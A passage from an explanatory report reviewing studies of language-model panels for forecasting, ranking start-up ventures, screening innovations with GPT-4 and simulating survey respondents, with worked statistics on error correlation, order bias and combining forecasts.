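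An organisation that asks three chatbots a bare question should not expect similar results. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models 3,000 questions from Polymarket, with no search and no market price. On the more recent questions, the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, while a constant forecast of the overall share of "yes" outcomes scored 0.216. Newer versions of Claude did no better than older ones. Three of the four had training data that extended into the "recent" period, which could only have helped them.

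### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment's July 2026 reply, *Not So Fast*, disputes the claim of parity. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the question because it sells superforecasters' services, but its objections deserve an answer on their merits.

Good Judgment's main complaint is that the Institute compares AI systems that keep improving with a human baseline from July 2024. The superforecasters in that baseline also worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts. Good Judgment's forecasters discuss questions and revise their answers, and the company cites randomised trials in which teams consistently beat individuals. Even if Cassi matches the 2024 baseline, it may not match the service that Good Judgment sells to clients.

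Good Judgment also objects to the questions. One market question was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which is unlike the problems that governments and companies bring to forecasters. Decision-makers often ask about new situations with little data, and a system that does well on football and temperature records may do worse on such questions.

Good Judgment suspects that some systems copy the market. Forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. In July 2026 the Financial Times compared an AI system with the market and with superforecasters on past interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve. By Good Judgment's account, the AI matched the market but did not beat it, and its written reasoning for one meeting described relying heavily on market data. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters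 put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s and the AI's was for a time below 90%. The Fed cut rates, so the superforecasters scored best, but a single meeting is little evidence of whether their certainty was justified.

The adjustment compares each forecaster with the market of the time, which makes the age of the human baseline less important. However, Cassi and the superforecasters have never answered the same question, so the comparison depends on markets being as hard to beat in 2026 as they were in 2024. The benchmark understates Cassi's performance if markets have become more accurate, and overstates its position relative to superforecasters if they have improved, perhaps by using AI. Dominus also checked whether the superforecasters' score was distorted by an unusual mix of easy and hard questions, and found that correcting for this barely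 changed it.

The published index can also mislead because it depends on the average difficulty of all the questions in the benchmark. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. On 11 August, the superforecasters stood at 75.6 and Cassi at 76.6. The superforecasters' forecasts had not changed, but their index had fallen because the average difficulty had risen. The adjusted score, on which lower is better, avoids this problem. Cassi scores −0.0220 and the superforecasters −0.0173, a gap well within the margin of error.

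A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, an earlier update on the benchmark, makes the opposite complaint: that comparing one model with the median of a group of superforecasters is unfair to the model, since a median usually beats most of the group's members. This is a fair point about single models, but less so about Cassi's system, which is itself a panel.

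The Forecasting Research Institute had conceded several of these points in its original announcement. It said that its human data dated from 2024 and that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it described the results as "more consistent with superforecaster parity than with outperformance". It also planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment responds that another round under the same conditions would only give a newer comparison that would go out of date in turn. It would prefer a continuing competition in which forecasters can update their answers and real decision-makers choose the topics.

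### Beating the market price

A system can match superforecasters and still add nothing to the public market price. Dominus compared the accuracy of 527 entries with the market's, using at least 50 resolved market questions for each entry. It found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. The correction is necessary because a few entries out of hundreds will look good by luck.

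Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before the correction. Dominus argues that the correction isn't needed for these two because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom the Institute chose as its comparison group before they made any forecasts. It is less convincing for Cassi, which attracted attention because it had topped this same leaderboard.

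The test is also harder because entrants saw a price that was ten days old when their forecasts were due, but are compared with the price on the due date. On 3,175 questions, the older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767, so some entrants may have beaten the older price but not the newer one. The Institute told Dominus that the newer price is the right comparison because entrants' tools let them look it up. By Dominus's calculation, copying the older price would score 70.93 on the index, and 69 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored higher, though this count doesn't allow for luck.

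The Institute also runs simple models without search tools, once with the market price in the prompt and once without. With the price, their median index was 68.1, lower than they would have scored by copying the price. Without it, the median was 51.5, barely above the 50 that a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time.

Two good forecasts of the same event should be similar, so close agreement with the market does not prove copying. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one of them wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right. An active market gives an organisation a strong and cheap baseline. But most of the questions that organisations face, such as whether a particular supplier will fail, have no market, and results on market questions are weaker evidence of how well a panel would do on questions without one.

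### Metaculus's professional forecasters

Metaculus's own contests avoid the problem of an old human baseline. In most seasons since mid-2024, it has had professional forecasters with strong records answer some of the same new questions as AI "bots", automated forecasting systems that companies and hobbyists enter. It then compares a team of professionals with a team of the ten best bots. The latest results are in Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, from December:

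| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The score is based on the logarithm of the probability that each team gave to what happened, and zero would be a tie. On yes/no questions, a score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and −0.26 means about 0.3% less.

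The professionals' lead in the summer was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). This implies a margin of error of about plus or minus six points, so either side could still have a modest advantage. But the change since the spring of 2025, when the bots trailed by 20 points, is too large to dismiss as noise. It also weakens one of Good Judgment's arguments. In July 2026 the company said that professionals had won every Metaculus contest "by a large margin", which was true of the results then available. The spring results were published in September as *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*.

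The best individual professionals remain ahead of the best individual bots. In a ranking of all summer participants, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine the season before.

Bots also compete with the public in the Metaculus Cup. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a newsletter article by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, reports that Preseen came third in the spring Cup and that bots held five of the top ten places partway through the summer Cup. The author considers such results closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head tests. He adds that top human forecasters already use AI for research, so these contests do not really compare people with machines.

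In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* went further and stated that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, which is slightly stronger than the Metaculus results support. The article also describes a weakness in *conditional* forecasting, which matters more to organisations because they often need such forecasts. For example, a company considering a price rise wants to know how many customers it will lose if it goes ahead. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten believed that the systems were still behind top superforecasters on these questions.

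### Do three models make the same mistakes?

A panel can be accurate even if its members are nearly identical, but then most of them are redundant. In the study that measured an error correlation of 0.77, Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 Metaculus questions that had already resolved, without access to search. Each model's error on a question was its forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1). GPT-4o's errors had a correlation of 0.82 with Claude's, and the other two pairs were close to 0.75. The models may have seen some of the answers in training (data leakage), but leaving out the most suspicious questions made almost no difference. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

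The correlation alone does not justify this conclusion, because all three errors are measured against the same outcome. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%. One forecaster says 80%, which is too high, and another says 60%, which is too low.

| | Forecaster A (80%) | Forecaster B (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Own mistake (forecast minus true chance) | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Error if the event happens | −0.2 | −0.4 |
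| Error if it does not happen | +0.8 | +0.6 |

Whatever happens, both errors have the same sign. Now suppose that the two forecasters face many such events and that each is ten points too high or too low at random, independently of the other. The variance of each forecaster's own mistakes is 0.1² = 0.01. The outcome adds a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which both forecasters share. The correlation between their errors is therefore:

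0.21 / (0.21 + 0.01) = 0.95

This correlation is higher than any Spiro measured, even though it comes from two forecasters whose mistakes are independent. Two forecasters who always knew the true chance would have a correlation of 1.

These two forecasters have a correlation of 0.95, which makes them equivalent to 1.02 independent ones under the formula for the effective number of models. That figure fits the small drop in Brier score from averaging them, from 0.22 to 0.215, but it understates how much averaging reduces their avoidable error. Chance accounts for 0.21 of each score, and averaging halves the rest, from 0.01 to 0.005.

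Spiro's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the 0.77 correlation reflects mistakes that the models share. After allowing for each model's overall bias, the variance of their errors averages about 0.16, so a correlation of 0.77 means that any two models share about 0.125 of it. The Metaculus community's Brier score on the same questions was 0.084, which includes both chance and the community's own mistakes, so chance probably accounts for no more than 0.084 of that 0.125. If chance accounts for the full 0.084, models with independent mistakes would still have shown a correlation of about 0.5.

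The measured correlation is clearly higher, so the models seem to share mistakes. Subtracting 0.084 from both the common variance and the total leaves a correlation of about 0.5 between the models' own mistakes. If chance accounts for less, the figure is closer to 0.77. At 0.5, three models are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, compared with 1.2 on Spiro's measure. The models saw only each question's title and background, while the community could follow events, so some of the shared mistakes may also come from missing news, which better search could correct.

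Spiro contrasts the 0.77 correlation with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but does not show that the human figures come from yes/no questions scored in the same way. Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between models' squared errors on recent questions. This figure also calls for caution, because a surprising outcome raises every model's squared error at once.

The three models' shared bias towards "yes" is firmer evidence of a common flaw. On average, they overestimated the probability of an event by 7 to 14 percentage points. Random variation largely cancels out in an average over 568 questions, so it cannot explain a bias of that size.

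### Choosing models for a panel

If leading models share many of their mistakes, the most accurate models do not necessarily make the best panel. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* examined how best to divide a fixed number of forecasts per question among models. With five forecasts, the best allocation used four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and a model with extra training in forecasting. The last two differed most from the rest. Taking all the forecasts from a single model was never the best choice.

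*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* proposes building such a panel one model at a time, each time adding the model that provides the most information about the right answer beyond what the existing members provide. This method may choose a weaker model that is right on different questions over a stronger one whose answers duplicate the panel's.

An organisation may also be unable to use the strongest model, because it costs too much or confidential data must stay on the organisation's own computers. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, used ForecastBench data to test whether two weaker models combined can match a stronger one. They divided 70 models into 16 overlapping groups, identified the most accurate model in each, and tested every pair of the others, 1,121 pairs in all. In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair matched or beat the group's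 best model.

That result is less encouraging for someone who has to choose a pair in advance. Only 28% of the pairs matched or beat the best model, and the researchers identified them from the test results. Those pairs were combined using weights learned from questions with known outcomes. With a simple average, only 6% of pairs succeeded. The learned weights do not have to add up to one, so they can correct a shared tilt towards "yes" as well as favour the better model. For example, weights of 0.4 and 0.4 turn forecasts of 60% and 70% into 52%.

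The researchers split the questions at random between learning the weights and testing them. An organisation has to learn its weights from past questions and apply them to future ones, which is harder if the models or the types of question change. Also, many of the gains were on financial questions, where even the best models scored between 0.210 and 0.247, not much better than answering 50% every time. On political questions, the best models scored between 0.075 and 0.111, and it was harder for pairs to match them.

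Combining two weaker models can be worthwhile even if the result does not beat the strongest model. A simple average was at least as accurate as both of its members in 66% of pairs, and a combination with learned weights was in 96%. Larger panels added little. With three models, the number of groups in which some combination matched the best model rose from 11 to 12, but with four or five it was 11 again.

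Very large panels can do much worse than small ones if they include weak members, so diversity helps only among reasonably good models. In Metaculus's summer contest, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, while the ten best bots scored −0.26. Wilson reports that teams of 30 or more also did worse than the top ten.

According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, discussion improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of one model. Giving each member different evidence also made them less likely to follow one another.

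### Adding models to an existing forecast

Many organisations already have a forecast, from a market, a sales team or a statistical model, and need to know whether a language model can improve it. The model does not have to be more accurate than the existing forecast to do so. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, describe a combination that moves part of the way from the existing forecast g towards the model's forecast f:

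Combined forecast = g + λ(f − g)

If λ is 0, the model has no influence, and if it is 1, the model replaces the existing forecast. With y as the outcome, the best value is:

λ = −E[(f − g)(g − y)] / E[(f − g)²]

Here E means the average over many questions. The formula gives the model weight only if its disagreements with the existing forecast tend to be in the direction of the truth. For example, if a market's prices are two percentage points too high on average and a model always forecasts ten points below the market, the best λ is 0.2, because moving a fifth of the way towards the model removes the market's bias. The model alone would be eight points too low on average, which is worse than the market, but combining the two still improves on the market's forecast, though it lowers the Brier score by only 0.02² = 0.0004.

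Tiwari and colleagues tested this on 4,974 questions with four open-weight models that had no access to search. The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts. Combining the models with those forecasts, using weights based only on earlier outcomes, improved the score by 3.35%. Almost none of the benefit came on Polymarket, where the Brier score fell only from 0.0601 to 0.0597, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On INFER, a smaller forecasting platform, it fell from 0.0716 to 0.0668.

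The models received less weight where more people took part. In the quarter of markets and crowds with the fewest participants, their combined weight averaged 0.20, compared with 0.03 in the quarter with the most. If a market's forecast is 70% and a model's is 55%, giving the model a weight of 0.20 produces a combined forecast of 67%, while a weight of 0.03 produces one of almost 70%. A model is therefore more likely to be useful alongside a small internal forecasting group than alongside a busy public market.

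These gains still need confirmation. On a separate set of 1,173 later questions, the improvement was about as large as before, but the margin of error included zero. The models in the study were also much weaker than today's best. Stronger models with web access might add more information, or they might find the market price and add less.

A model can contribute less when it sees the existing forecast first. When Tiwari and colleagues showed models that forecast, the potential gain from combining the two fell by about half. Schoenegger and colleagues found something similar in the silicon crowd study, where they asked GPT-4 and Claude 2 for forecasts, then showed them the human median and let them revise. GPT-4's Brier score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. But simply averaging each model's original forecast with the human median did better, scoring 0.13 for GPT-4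 and 0.14 for Claude 2.

People and models may also share biases. In Spiro's data, the models overestimated the chance of events in technology by 25 percentage points, and human forecasters had done the same before ChatGPT existed. The human figure comes from only 16 questions, but models could plausibly learn such a bias from what people write.

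## Panels that rank ventures and business strategies

Forecasting panels give each event a probability, but many business decisions call for a ranking. A fund that can back five of its sixty start-up applicants needs to know which look strongest, even if nobody can say how likely each one is to succeed. Two studies of language models that produce such rankings seem to contradict each other. In the first, combining many judgements brought the models' rankings close to those of human experts. In the second, hardly any combination did better than the best single model.

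### From pairs to a ranking

Both studies used *pairwise comparison*. A model reads two proposals and predicts which will do better, then repeats this for other pairs. Each proposal's number of wins determines its rank. Choosing between two proposals is easier than ranking thirty at once, and a single bad answer has little effect on the ranking because each proposal is compared many times.

The method's main weakness is *order bias*, a tendency to favour a proposal because of its position in the prompt. Columbia Business School describes research by Melanie Brucks and Olivier Toubia in which ChatGPT and other models overwhelmingly favoured the first option, no matter how the researchers worded the question or labelled the answers.

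Suppose a model firmly prefers venture A to venture C but cannot separate B from either of them, and in doubtful cases picks whichever it reads first. Showing it every pair in both orders takes six comparisons:

| Shown first | Shown second | Model picks |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | A |
| B | A | B |
| B | C | B |
| C | B | C |
| A | C | A |
| C | A | A |

A has three wins, B has two and C has one. The bias gave one win to each side of every doubtful pair, so it cancelled out, and the one real preference decided the ranking. But if the model compares each pair only once, in the orders B–A, C–B and A–C, it picks B, C and A. Each venture then has one win, so there is no ranking. Repeating those three comparisons a hundred times would not help, because every run has the same bias.

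### Sixty business models, judged twice over

Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, ran two studies. The first used 60 business models written by an AI, and the second used 60 that entrants had submitted to a competition. The researchers paired business models from the same industry and asked language models which was more likely to succeed. They used language models from five companies, varied the prompt, and told them to answer in roles such as founder, investor or industry expert. Human experts compared the same business models.

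Single judgements were unreliable because they often changed with the order in which two business models were presented. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI in Strategic Decision-Making*, a summary of the research, gives the share of pairs on which an AI model made the same choice in both orders. In the first study, the highest share was 80.9%, for GPT-4 Turbo with a prompt that asked it to reason step by step, while the share for Claude 2 with a basic prompt was 42.2%. In the second study, shares ranged from 29.9% for GPT-3.5 to 78.1% for Llama 3.

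A model that tossed a coin would be consistent on half the pairs, so the lowest figures cannot come from random answers alone. If a model's choice doesn't depend on the proposals and it picks its favoured position with probability f, it will be consistent with probability 2f(1 − f). An f of about 0.82 gives 30% consistency, close to the result for GPT-3.5. Some of the models studied favoured the first position and others the second, so mixing models might cancel part of the bias, but swapping the order is more reliable.

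Combining all the AI models, roles and prompts produced rankings much closer to the experts'. In both studies, the share of comparisons each business model won correlated at about 0.67 with the share it won among experts. The combined ranking picked the experts' favourite in five of ten industries in the first study and four of ten in the second. If each industry had six business models, a random pick would match the experts in fewer than two industries. Human non-experts matched them in two in the first study.

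Using a wider variety of models, roles and prompts improved agreement modestly, and adding more evaluations improved it more. More evaluations helped because a single answer that changes when the order changes contains a lot of error that averaging can remove. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that thirty runs of a small model were worth little more than one because the small models' errors were mostly the same from run to run.

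### Agreeing with experts and being right

These results measure agreement with experts, although the Institute's summary presents them as an improvement in accuracy. The researchers did not test whether the higher-ranked business models made more money. They could not realistically have tested this for the first 60 models, because an AI had invented them.

High agreement with experts says surprisingly little about accuracy unless the experts are themselves very accurate. If a panel's ranking has a correlation of a with the experts' ranking, and the experts' ranking has a correlation of b with the outcomes, the panel's own correlation with the outcomes must lie within these limits:

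ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With a = 0.67 and b = 0.45, this is 0.30 ± 0.66, or anything from −0.36 to 0.96. The panel could be far better than the experts, or worse than a random order. (The value for b is the score of the best human investor in the Kickstarter tournament described below, so this is an illustration and not an estimate for Doshi's panel.)

*Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024), an earlier study, has the same limitation. It compared a language model's evaluations of business plans from a start-up competition with those of venture capitalists and angel investors, and concluded that models can evaluate strategies at a level comparable to investors. But the correlation of 0.52 between the two sets of evaluations doesn't show that either was right.

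Models and experts could also agree because both reflect the same fashions. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, put seven common business dilemmas to ChatGPT, Claude and other models. The models mostly recommended differentiation over competing on standard products, and long-term strategies over short-term ones, even when details of the company changed. A panel of these models would rank a plan to stand out from competitors above a plan to sell a plain product cheaply, even in markets where the cheaper product would win. Swapping the order of the options or adding models would not correct this. Experts who had absorbed the same management literature might well approve of the ranking.

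A panel's agreement with a competition's judges is the right measure if the organisers trust those judges and only want to reproduce their first round at lower cost, but an investor who wants to make money needs a panel that predicts outcomes.

### Thirty Kickstarter projects

The second study, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), a draft paper from February, compared predictive rankings of 30 American technology projects with their outcomes. The projects were raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site where backers pledge money towards a product that usually doesn't exist yet. All 30 launched after the models' training data ended. The test was prospective because the researchers collected every ranking between 31 October and 2 November 2025 and deposited them in a public archive before the results were in.

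GPT-5 wrote a summary of about 500 words for each project, leaving out its name, the site and the money raised so far. Nineteen language models then each compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons per model. For each comparison, the model wrote a short analysis before choosing the project it expected to raise more.

The researchers also recruited 346 managers, who each made three comparisons, and combined their choices into one ranking. Three investors, all current MBA students or recent graduates, ranked the 30 projects from printed summaries while being filmed and without using any technology.

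The measure of success was rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With d as the difference between a project's two ranks and n as the number of projects:

Rank correlation = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

For example, if a forecaster ranks five projects correctly except for swapping the first with the second and the fourth with the fifth, the squared rank differences (Σd²) sum to 4 and the rank correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

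| Ranking | Rank correlation with money raised |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini combined | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 |
| Three best models combined | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and the best investor combined | 0.67 |
| Best investor | 0.45 |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 |

Gemini put about 79% of project pairs in the right order, and the best investor 67%. With only 30 projects, a score below about 0.31 could easily be luck, so the best investor was the only human evaluator who clearly did better than chance. Gemini's lead over that investor is uncertain (p = 0.063), but its lead over the managers is well supported (p = 0.001).

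The managers may have had a slightly different task in mind, because their information sheet described it as judging which venture was "more promising", while the question itself was about money raised. The instructions also confused agreement with accuracy, since the accuracy bonus would depend on how closely the managers' forecasts matched the collective wisdom of the crowd. Some managers may therefore have tried to guess what other people would choose.

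### Why combining rarely helped

Csaszar and colleagues state in their abstract that no panel, and no combination of people and models, outperformed the best single model. Their detailed results contain one exception, the pair that scored 0.77, but its 0.03 lead over Gemini is not statistically significant. It was the only one of 253 possible pairs to beat Gemini, and with so many pairs, one might do so by luck.

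The benefit of combining two rankings depends on how good each is and how much they agree. If the two have correlations of r₁ and r₂ with the outcome and c with each other, then averaging their standardised scores gives:

Combined correlation = (r₁ + r₂) / √(2(1 + c))

The formula is exact for ordinary correlations and a good approximation for ranks. Gemini scored 0.74 and the best investor 0.45. The highest correlation that Csaszar and colleagues report between an investor and a leading model is 0.58, and with c = 0.58 the formula gives 0.67, which matches the observed result. For the combination to beat Gemini alone, an investor who scored 0.45 would need a correlation with Gemini below about 0.29. Two strong models are about equally accurate, but combining them adds little if their rankings are too similar. If the correlation between their rankings is 0.8, combining scores of 0.74 and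 0.71 gives only 0.76.

These results concern rankings that people and models made separately. Discussing the projects with a model might still help, though the pooled experiments on people working with AI give little reason to expect better decisions.

The formula also helps explain why the two studies' results seem to conflict. Doshi and colleagues started from single comparisons, many of which changed when the two options were presented in the opposite order. In Csaszar and colleagues' Kickstarter tournament, each "single" model had already made 870 comparisons, covering every pair in both orders, so its ranking was itself an aggregate. Before Csaszar and colleagues combined any models, this aggregation had probably already produced most of the improvement that Doshi and colleagues found.

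Further repetition made almost no difference on average. When Csaszar and colleagues ran the whole tournament ten times with each of four cheaper models, three improved slightly and the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, fell from 0.46 to 0.30.

The studies also used different baselines. Doshi and colleagues showed that a panel does better than a typical single judgement, while Csaszar and colleagues asked whether a panel beats the best model. Both results can be true, as they were in the benchmark on Colombian law.

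### Could anyone have picked the best model?

Csaszar and colleagues repeated the tournament with 26 later projects. Gemini scored 0.63 this time, and GPT-5 with high reasoning effort came out ahead at 0.69. GPT-5 Mini, second in the first tournament, fell to 0.49. Across the 19 models, the two sets of results had a rank correlation of 0.54, so past performance was a useful but unreliable guide to a model's later performance.

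An organisation without past results might choose by published test scores. Csaszar and colleagues compared the models' performance with three such tests:

- Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of very hard expert questions, would have pointed to GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. It was among the leaders in the first tournament and the best in the second.
- MMLU-Pro, a test of broad academic knowledge, would have pointed to Claude Opus 4.1, which finished near the bottom of the models in the first tournament.
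- LiveCodeBench, a programming test, would have pointed to DeepSeek's reasoning model.

Humanity's Last Exam was the only test with a statistically significant relationship to performance, and it accounted for about a third of the variation between models. But the researchers found this after the outcomes were known. Beforehand, broad knowledge would have seemed just as sensible a basis for choosing a model to judge start-ups.

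A model picked at random would have scored 0.51 on average in the first tournament, compared with 0.69 for the three best combined. But that trio also benefits from hindsight, because the researchers chose it by its results, and larger panels did worse as they added weaker models. In practice, the choice is often between one model that did well on similar past decisions and a small panel of such models. On this evidence, using the panel would lose little accuracy and give some protection if one model does worse than expected, as GPT-5 Mini did.

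### How much thirty projects can show

Thirteen of the 30 projects on the published list were in categories for physical products, such as hardware, gadgets and wearables, and the other 17 were apps, software or websites. The eight that raised the most money were all physical products. A simple baseline that only ranks physical products above the rest has a rank correlation of 0.63 with the outcomes, which is higher than the score of any human evaluator or of the average model.

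This rule also benefits from hindsight, since it was based on the outcomes. But it still scores 0.58 on the 26 later projects, compared with 0.63 for Gemini and 0.49 for GPT-5 Mini. Much of the apparent strategic foresight in this tournament may therefore be knowledge that Kickstarter backers like gadgets. That knowledge is still useful, and the managers seem to have lacked it or not applied it, but a fund wouldn't need a language model to act on it.

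The models did identify the biggest successes better than this rule. Csaszar and colleagues measured how much money each evaluator's top five projects raised, as a share of the total for the five that raised the most. Five physical products picked at random would capture 42% on average. Eleven models captured more than 83%, as did the managers' combined ranking, despite its poor rank correlation. The best investor captured 50%.

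This measure depends almost entirely on two projects, a ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner, which raised $481,926 and $428,684. Together they account for 78% of the best possible total, and an evaluator who left either out of the top five could not have captured more than 66% of it. Five physical products chosen at random would include both about 13% of the time, so a model that picked both probably wasn't just lucky. But the leading models' rankings are too similar for their eleven successes to count as independent.

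Csaszar and colleagues compare their setting, Kickstarter, to the fruit fly, which is easy to study but differs in obvious ways from the organisms people care about most. Backers decide within weeks, and the forecaster's later actions don't affect whether a project succeeds. A company that buys a competitor may wait years for the result, which will depend partly on how well it merges the two businesses and how other competitors react. A Kickstarter project that raises its money also still has to make and deliver its product.

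The projects in the tournament also varied widely in quality. Six of the 30 raised less than $100, and a competent evaluator can score well by recognising the hopeless ones. A board choosing between three acquisition targets sees only candidates that have survived several rounds of scrutiny, so the differences between them are smaller and rankings are less reliable. The tournament is therefore better evidence about the initial screening of many proposals than about the final choice.

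### Screening health innovations with GPT-4

A first sift is also where organisations have the most to gain from help. Venture capital firms consider about 101 opportunities for every deal they close, according to research cited in *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025). Lane and her colleagues ran a field experiment with MIT Solve, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology programme that funds social enterprises. They randomly picked 48 of the 531 submissions to its 2024 health equity challenge. The screeners were 72 experts connected with MIT Solve and 156 students or recent graduates.

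Each screener decided whether submissions should go through to the next round, under two of three conditions:

- *Human only*: no AI recommendation.
- *Black-box AI*: GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the submission on each criterion, with no reasons.
- *Narrative AI*: the same recommendations, each with a written rationale.

Three of the five criteria were fairly objective, such as whether the innovation had at least reached the prototype stage. The other two were subjective: whether the application was complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to deserve an external reviewer's time.

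| | Human only | Black-box AI | Narrative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with GPT-4 overall | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Agreed when GPT-4 recommended a fail | 38% | about 60% | 65% |
| Agreed when GPT-4 recommended a pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |

Most of the change came from the recommendation alone. Adding a rationale made no significant difference when GPT-4 recommended a pass or a fail on objective criteria. But when it recommended a fail on subjective criteria, screeners followed it 12 percentage points more often if they could read a rationale. Experts were as susceptible as students. Screeners can check the application to see whether a prototype exists, but a fluent paragraph on why an idea is weak is harder to refute, especially in the two and a half minutes allowed per submission.

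Lane and colleagues caution that these rationales are plausible stories that fit the recommendation and may not show how the model reached it. A screener who finds a rationale convincing has therefore learned little about whether the recommendation is right.

Screeners with AI help were also 9 percentage points more likely to reject a submission. This follows largely from how the researchers set up the tool, although the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making* describes it as greater rigour. GPT-4 scored each submission on each criterion, and the researchers set the pass mark at 75% because MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half. The tool rejected 28 of the 48 submissions (58%). Screeners working alone rejected roughly 31%, and those with AI help came closer to the tool's rate. A lower pass mark might have made the same screeners more lenient.

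### Did the explanations improve decisions?

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the research, reports that across the 3,002 decisions, screening was better with AI recommendations than without them, whether or not they came with written rationales. Screeners followed the recommendations more often when rationales were included, but their decisions were no better than with recommendations alone. These results support using the recommendations, but they are also a reason not to treat written rationales as a safeguard.

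The researchers also found signs that rationales may lead screeners to reject more high-potential, unconventional ideas. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that rationales can suppress "productive overrides", when a person correctly rejects a flawed recommendation. However, screeners who clicked around more when GPT-4 recommended failing an idea on objective criteria were more likely to overrule it, especially if they had a rationale to examine. They may have found mistakes by reading closely, or they may have already disagreed and looked for evidence.

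Shared advice can also weaken a check that MIT Solve already had. Two screeners normally judge each submission separately and meet only if they disagree. Suppose GPT-4 wrongly recommends rejecting a good idea, and screeners agree with it as often as they agreed with its fail recommendations in general. Without seeing the recommendation, each screener would reject the idea 38% of the time, and both would reject it 14% of the time (0.38²). If both read the recommendation and its rationale, each would reject the idea 65% of the time, and both would reject it 42% of the time. The pair would then discard the good idea without discussion three times as often. Showing the recommendation to only one screener would preserve more of their independence.

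An organisation might never notice such losses, because a funder usually sees results only from the ideas it supports. Csaszar and colleagues could count every mistake because Kickstarter publishes what every project raised, including those that an evaluator ranked last. To find out whether its screening rejects good ideas, a funder would have to let through a few that the model and the screeners wanted to reject, and track their results.

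## Simulated respondents used in place of surveys

Predicting which ventures will succeed partly means predicting what customers want. The usual method is to survey them, but surveys are slow and expensive, and few people now respond. Some companies and researchers therefore ask a language model to answer as the customers would, and treat the totals as estimates of opinion or demand.

### How a simulated survey works

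Researchers call the result a *silicon sample*. *Tastes without distinction* (2026), a study of cultural tastes, follows the usual procedure:

1. Take the characteristics of a real person who answered a survey, such as age, education and income.
2. Instruct a model to adopt that persona.
3. Ask it the survey's questions, with the same answer options.
4. Repeat this for every person in the survey and add up the answers.

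A silicon sample is a panel of models in which each run gets a different description of a person, so any bias that the runs share remains when their answers are combined. The study used three models to collect 60 simulated answers for each of 9,249 people, or 554,940 in all.

A *digital twin* is a more detailed simulated respondent that imitates one particular person. The model receives an interview with that person or their answers to hundreds of questions, and predicts how they would answer new ones.

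### Who uses them

Several polling companies have confirmed that they use or are testing simulated respondents. Marlar and Ritter's *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* describes Gallup's work with the start-up Simile to build AI agents from in-depth interviews with about 1,000 members of Gallup's panel. Gallup will not use the agents for its published population estimates or tracking surveys, but it thinks they could help test draft questions and explore new ideas before a full survey.

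YouGov already sells Parallax, which combines twins of its panel members with quick surveys of real people. YouGov acknowledges that simulated answers alone cannot have a margin of error. Ipsos has announced a partnership with Stanford University to build and test its own panels of twins. On its website, Simile quotes executives at CVS Health, Suntory Beverages & Food and Banco Itaú praising its simulations. These testimonials show that the companies are customers, but not that the simulations were accurate.

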